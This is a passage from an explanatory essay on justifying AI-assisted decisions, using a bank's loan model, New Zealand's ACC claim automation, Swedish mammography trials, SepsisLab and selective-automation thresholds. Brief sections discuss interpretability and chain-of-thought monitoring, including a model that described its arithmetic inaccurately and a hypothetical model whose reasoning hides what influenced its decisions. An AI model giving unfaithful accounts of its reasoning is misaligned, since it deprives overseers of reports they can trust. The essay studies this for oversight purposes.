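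Features show what a network represents, but a reviewer also needs to know how the network gets from the application to the refusal. Researchers study this by tracing circuits, the connections through which some features activate others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated and led it to answer Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, even though it had not written that step down.

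The method also revealed that a model had explained its own arithmetic incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the approximate total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they recovered only part of the mechanism. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. The woman's account history is much longer. AI agents could now do some of this work, but they would still have to deal with whatever the features leave out.

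A simpler method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one thing in the hidden state. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The bank could train a probe to detect whether the model represents an applicant as divorced, but it would need labelled examples. Like the outcome checks for discrimination, the probe would detect only what someone had chosen to test for, and a positive result would not show that the divorce affected the decision.

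In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki compares the study of neural networks to neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms, but they cannot describe the overall behaviour in a way that people can fully understand. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Monitors with that access could warn an officer that something is wrong with a decision, even if nobody can yet use the internals to explain it fully.

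### What this means for the loan officer

The argument from working memory is strongest for long problems whose steps depend on each other. A loan decision may take an officer ten minutes, but much of that time is spent reading, which a model does in parallel. Even models before Astra could probably make many such decisions without writing out their reasoning. A chain of thought that gives a persuasive reason for refusing the woman is therefore weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than one that works through a long proof.

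The bank does not have to use the most capable model. If a smaller one decides loan applications equally well when it reasons for longer, the monitorability tax may be justified. The bank could also use the large model for long investigations, such as tracing a suspected fraud through hundreds of accounts, where more of the reasoning has to appear in text.

Public reporting can give the bank limited help in choosing. According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report includes evaluations, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five loan applications and five decisions would not show the bank whether the model's reasoning reveals what influenced it.

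The bank can test that itself if it has access to the reasoning. Suppose it adds an irrelevant remark about the applicant to 1,000 old applications and runs each one several times with and without the remark. With the old model, the remark changes 50 decisions, and its influence is visible in the reasoning for 40 of them. With a new model, the remark also changes 50 decisions, but its influence is visible in the reasoning for only 25. Officers who relied on the reasoning would report fewer problems after the upgrade, even though the remark had affected just as many applicants.

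## Dividing the work so that the model need not be explained

A loan officer wouldn't have to read a model's reasoning if she could justify the bank's decision without it. Buijsman proposes dividing the work so that she can. In his view the final decision has to be explainable, so an opaque model may contribute to it if a person can give the reasons without citing the model. He would avoid models whose output is the same, or nearly the same, as the decision, because then the person can do little but agree or disagree. The bank's network is such a model, since its estimate of 15 percent settles whether the woman gets her loan.

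Buijsman considers opacity a strong reason to give a model a different role, but not a reason to ban it. His examples come from insurance, breast screening and sepsis diagnosis.

### An insurer whose model can't refuse a claim

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is a state insurer that covers injuries from accidents in New Zealand, whoever was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts 96 percent of them. A technical report by ACC (2018) describes how it automated most of the approvals:

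1. A model estimates the probability that ACC will accept the claim, based mainly on the diagnosis.
2. If the probability is above a threshold, ACC accepts the claim without human review.
3. If it is just below the threshold, another model estimates how costly the claim will be, and ACC accepts the cheap ones.
4. All other claims go to an employee.

The software can't decline a claim. In Buijsman's account, employees assess the referred claims without help from the AI and pay many of them. Someone whose claim fails can ask the employee for reasons and dispute them. Nobody needs to contest a payment, so Buijsman thinks the automatic approvals only have to be reliable.

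The arrangement saved a lot of time. ACC automatically approved 1.18 million claims in the first year, according to a 2019 review released with its *Your Official Information Act request, reference* (2022). The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20 percent to 65 percent.

But the model in this example can be explained. ACC chose logistic regression partly because staff can see how each fact affects the score, which also made the model easy to correct. When an audit found that the model had accepted injuries with no outside cause, ACC added words such as "yawn" to the terms that lower a claim's score. An opaque model could do the same job, but it would have been harder to correct.

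ACC has since given a language model a job that carries more risk for claimants. News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026) describes HICO, a tool in full use since June 2026. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and searches medical notes, scan results and call transcripts to find people whose weekly compensation ACC could suspend. A case manager and then a clinical advisor review each flagged file. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged files by late November. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that ACC denies using the tool to cut costs and says people still make every decision.

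HICO could meet Buijsman's condition as he states it. If the advisor can justify a suspension on medical grounds, she doesn't have to mention the tool. But the claimant can still ask why ACC reopened her file and not her neighbour's, and the only answer is that an opaque model picked it. The advisor also knows that the model picked the file as one to suspend. ACC should be able to explain the selection as well as the decision.

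### Two readers who can't see each other's answers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that added an AI as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. No reader saw the others' answers. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for tests. Because all three read every scan, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

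| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI did at least as well as two radiologists. If a woman has cancer, the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, which a pathologist can explain without mentioning the AI. If the hospital sends her home, a radiologist has looked at her scan and can say what he saw.

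Buijsman leaves out the discussion between the two radiologists, who could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. The readers were therefore independent only at the first stage. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), replacing one radiologist with the AI produced 21 percent more abnormal first readings but 4 percent fewer recalls, so the radiologists dismissed many of the flags during discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had. Radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags.

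The Stockholm trial didn't check women whom every reader had cleared, so it can't show how many cancers they all missed. The MASAI trial, the large Swedish trial that cut reading work by 44 percent, followed women for two years to find out. Its AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after the screening failed to detect it.

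| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. The trial shows that halving the human readings for most women didn't lead to many more missed cancers. Most of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent comes from extra cancers found at screening, and some of those might never have caused harm.

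MASAI divided the work differently from Buijsman's proposal. The AI determined how much attention each scan got and never cleared a woman by itself, but it also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they didn't judge independently of it.

Results elsewhere have been less favourable. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a cohort study of the BreastScreen programme, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI cut reading by 41.4 percent but slightly lowered the number of cancers found. The study could not fully count the cancers that only the AI detected, because nobody had followed them up.

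### Suggesting a test instead of a diagnosis

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a sepsis alert that calculated a risk score and warned them when it was high. The clinicians found the alert unhelpful, and some saw it as a competitor. The researchers then built SepsisLab, which helps at an earlier stage by suggesting laboratory tests.

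A patient who has just arrived has few test results. SepsisLab fills the gaps with many plausible values, calculates the risk for each set and measures how much the answers vary. It then ranks the missing tests by how much each would narrow the range. The program recommends more tests when its uncertainty passes a threshold:

uncertainty = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of sepsis. With logarithms to base 2, uncertainty is 1 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.29 when *p* is 5 percent. On past hospital records, the model's AUC was 0.79 without laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. It was 0.89 when the program chose which results to use, even though the program chose fewer than a tenth of them.

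A doctor who diagnoses sepsis after these tests can point to the results. Buijsman admires the design for this reason, but he is wrong that it doesn't predict the risk of sepsis. SepsisLab displays the current risk and a forecast for the next four hours, so a doctor could follow the score and cite the tests afterwards. The evidence for the design is also thin. The same six clinicians tried the prototype for about half an hour each and liked it, but nobody measured whether they made better diagnoses.

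Removing the score would bring the tool closer to Buijsman's proposal, but the model would still influence what evidence the doctor has. If the model never suggests the test that would have revealed an infection, she may give a clear and honest explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Buijsman accepts that doctors must stay good at choosing tests themselves.

### When should a model decide alone?

ACC's system is an example of selective automation, in which a model decides the cases it is likely to get right and refers the others:

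1. The model gives an answer and an estimate, *e*, of the chance that the answer is wrong.
2. If *e* is below a threshold *t*, the answer takes effect.
3. If not, a person decides.

To choose *t*, the bank can compare what it expects to lose either way. Letting the model decide costs *e* × *M* on average, where *M* is the cost of a model error. Sending the case to an officer costs *R* for the review plus *h* × *H*, where *h* is the officer's error rate and *H* is the cost of her errors. The threshold is the point where the two are equal:

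*t* = (*R* + *hH*) ÷ *M*

Suppose any wrong decision costs £2,000, a review costs £20 and officers get 4 percent of cases wrong. Then *t* is (20 + 80) ÷ 2,000, or 5 percent. The table applies this to 10,000 applications.

| Applications | Model's chance of error | Cost if the model decides | Cost if officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 easy ones | 1% | £140,000 | £700,000 |
| 2,000 less easy ones | 4% | £160,000 | £200,000 |
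| 1,000 hard ones | 20% | £400,000 | £100,000 |

The total is £400,000 if officers decide only the hard cases, £700,000 if the model decides everything, and £1 million if officers decide everything.

The threshold changes with the costs. If model errors cost £4,000 because they take longer to discover, *t* falls to 2.5 percent and the less easy cases go to officers too. If officers are wrong 10 percent of the time, *t* rises to 11 percent, because asking them gains less. A shortage of staff also raises *t*. At first ACC automatically accepted 70 percent of ordinary claims, but reviewing the rest put so much pressure on its staff that it relaxed the threshold after four weeks. By early 2019 it was accepting 90 percent.

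The formula would also let a confident model refuse people by itself. Buijsman's insurance example adds the rule that the model may only approve. The bank could adopt that rule too, but it would then pay for reviews that are wasteful according to the formula.

### What overconfidence does to the threshold

A model is overconfident if it is wrong more often than it estimates. Suppose the bank's model estimates a 4 percent chance of error on the 2,000 less easy applications, but the true figure is 12 percent. Those applications cost £480,000 instead of £160,000, which brings the total to £720,000. If officers had decided those applications, the total would have been £440,000. The officers won't notice the problem, because they see only the hard cases, where the model's estimate is accurate.

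The bank can find out by checking a random sample of automatic decisions. Among 100 of the harder ones, it would expect 4 errors but find about 12. ACC published enough test results for a similar comparison. The table shows the diagnoses that ACC would add to its automatic approvals each time it lowered its threshold.

| Diagnoses added | Model's estimated chance of decline | Share that ACC later declined |
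|---|---|---|
| The first 10% | Under 0.09% | 0.02% |
| From 40% to 50% | 0.22–0.29% | 0.14% |
| From 70% to 80% | 0.57–0.91% | 0.67% |
| From 80% to 90% | 0.91–2.27% | 1.49% |

The model wasn't overconfident in any of these groups. Most of the later declines followed new information, so they weren't really the model's mistakes. The average can also mislead. With 90 percent of diagnoses approved automatically, ACC later declined only 0.35 percent of them, but 1.49 percent of the last ones added to reach that level. When ACC considers relaxing its threshold, it should look at the decline rate among the cases it would add.

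Estimates that are accurate in one place may not be accurate in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. A hospital that let the AI clear scans by itself would have used the wrong threshold until somebody checked.

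### Opaque systems that already decide alone

Regulators have allowed some opaque systems to act without a reviewer. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 people at ten primary-care sites, it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91 percent of those without it. The agency limited its use to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinal damage from the disease. The maker accepts liability for the program's errors and carries malpractice insurance.

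A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist, who can explain the diagnosis. A patient with a negative result is told to return in a year, and nobody can tell her why the program found nothing. About one in eight patients with the disease wrongly gets a negative result. Unlike ACC, which could safely automate the answer people want to hear, a screening program does harm when it wrongly gives that answer.

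A driverless taxi has to brake before a person could review the decision. Waymo, the largest US operator, instead offers a record of its crashes. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The cars run only where the company has permission and has mapped the streets, and an injured person can bring a claim against the company.

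That is strong evidence about injuries but not about deaths, which are much rarer. Even with no deaths in 56.7 million miles, the true rate could, by the 3/*n* rule, be as high as about 5 per 100 million miles, roughly four times the US average. A good average can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

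In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Doctronic's program renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The program can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and the list excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. The company's malpractice insurance covers the program. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but even if all 250 were correct, the error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. Doctronic also reported that its program agreed with doctors on treatment in 99 percent of 500 urgent-care cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous.

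In all three cases, regulators accepted measured results, a narrow task and a company that pays for mistakes. Insurance can compensate a patient who gets the wrong drug, but her doctor can't use it to identify other patients at risk.

### Errors nobody looks for, and scores staff can guess

Selective automation concentrates human attention on the referred cases, so errors in the others can go unnoticed. To catch such errors, ACC had staff check about 650 automatic approvals a week. After 37,000 checks, they had found 7 claims that ACC should not have accepted. Its consultants advised rebuilding the model if staff ever found more than 30 such claims in 20,000.

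This is good evidence that the system worked in its first year. ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*, a procedure last edited in 2023, describes narrower checks. Staff review claims that scored just above the threshold and confirm only that the decision was right given the information on the claim. Checking these borderline claims is an efficient way to find out whether the threshold is too low, but it can't reveal errors in claims that scored well above it, such as those from a clinic that routinely describes old injuries as fresh sprains. To find those errors, ACC would need to sample from all its approvals and sometimes contact the patient.

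Employees may also work out how the model rated a claim. Suppose staff would decline 40 of every 1,000 claims, and the model approves 900, including 3 of those 40. The other 37 are among the 100 claims that go to an employee. She will soon learn that a claim on her desk is about nine times as likely as the average claim to warrant declining, even if she never sees a score. She may also be able to look the score up, since it appears in the claimant's claim information, according to ACC's *How we assess claims*.

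ACC could make referral a weaker sign that a claim should fail by mixing in some high-scoring claims at random. If it added 50 to the 100 already referred, only about a quarter of the claims the reviewer sees should fail. ACC could also use her decisions on those 50 to audit the automatic approvals. She would have 50 more claims to review for every 1,000 submitted.

### Decisions that can't be split

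ACC can approve one claim without refusing another, but each applicant an employer invites to fill one of 50 interview places leaves fewer places for the rest. If the employer's model automatically invites the 50 highest scorers, the model has also rejected everyone else, and no person can explain why. The employer could let the model fill 20 places and have recruiters fill the other 30 without seeing the scores. Even then, an applicant who just missed out might have got one of the 20 places under a different model.

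Lending is easier to divide. The bank could approve everyone whose estimated risk is below 10 percent and send the remaining applications, including the one from the woman with the £30,000 income, to officers who don't see the estimate. If an officer refused her, she would get the officer's actual reasons and could dispute them.

This might lead the bank to make more mistakes. Suppose the network would get 200 of every 1,000 referred applications wrong, and officers working without it would get 250 wrong. The bank would then make 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 so that it could give a reason to everyone it refuses. But officers who ask for evidence that the network never had, such as a new employment contract, might get only 150 wrong, which would be fewer than the network. The bank can find out which is true by having officers decide a few hundred old applications without the network's estimate,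 though it can check their decisions only for borrowers who got their loans.
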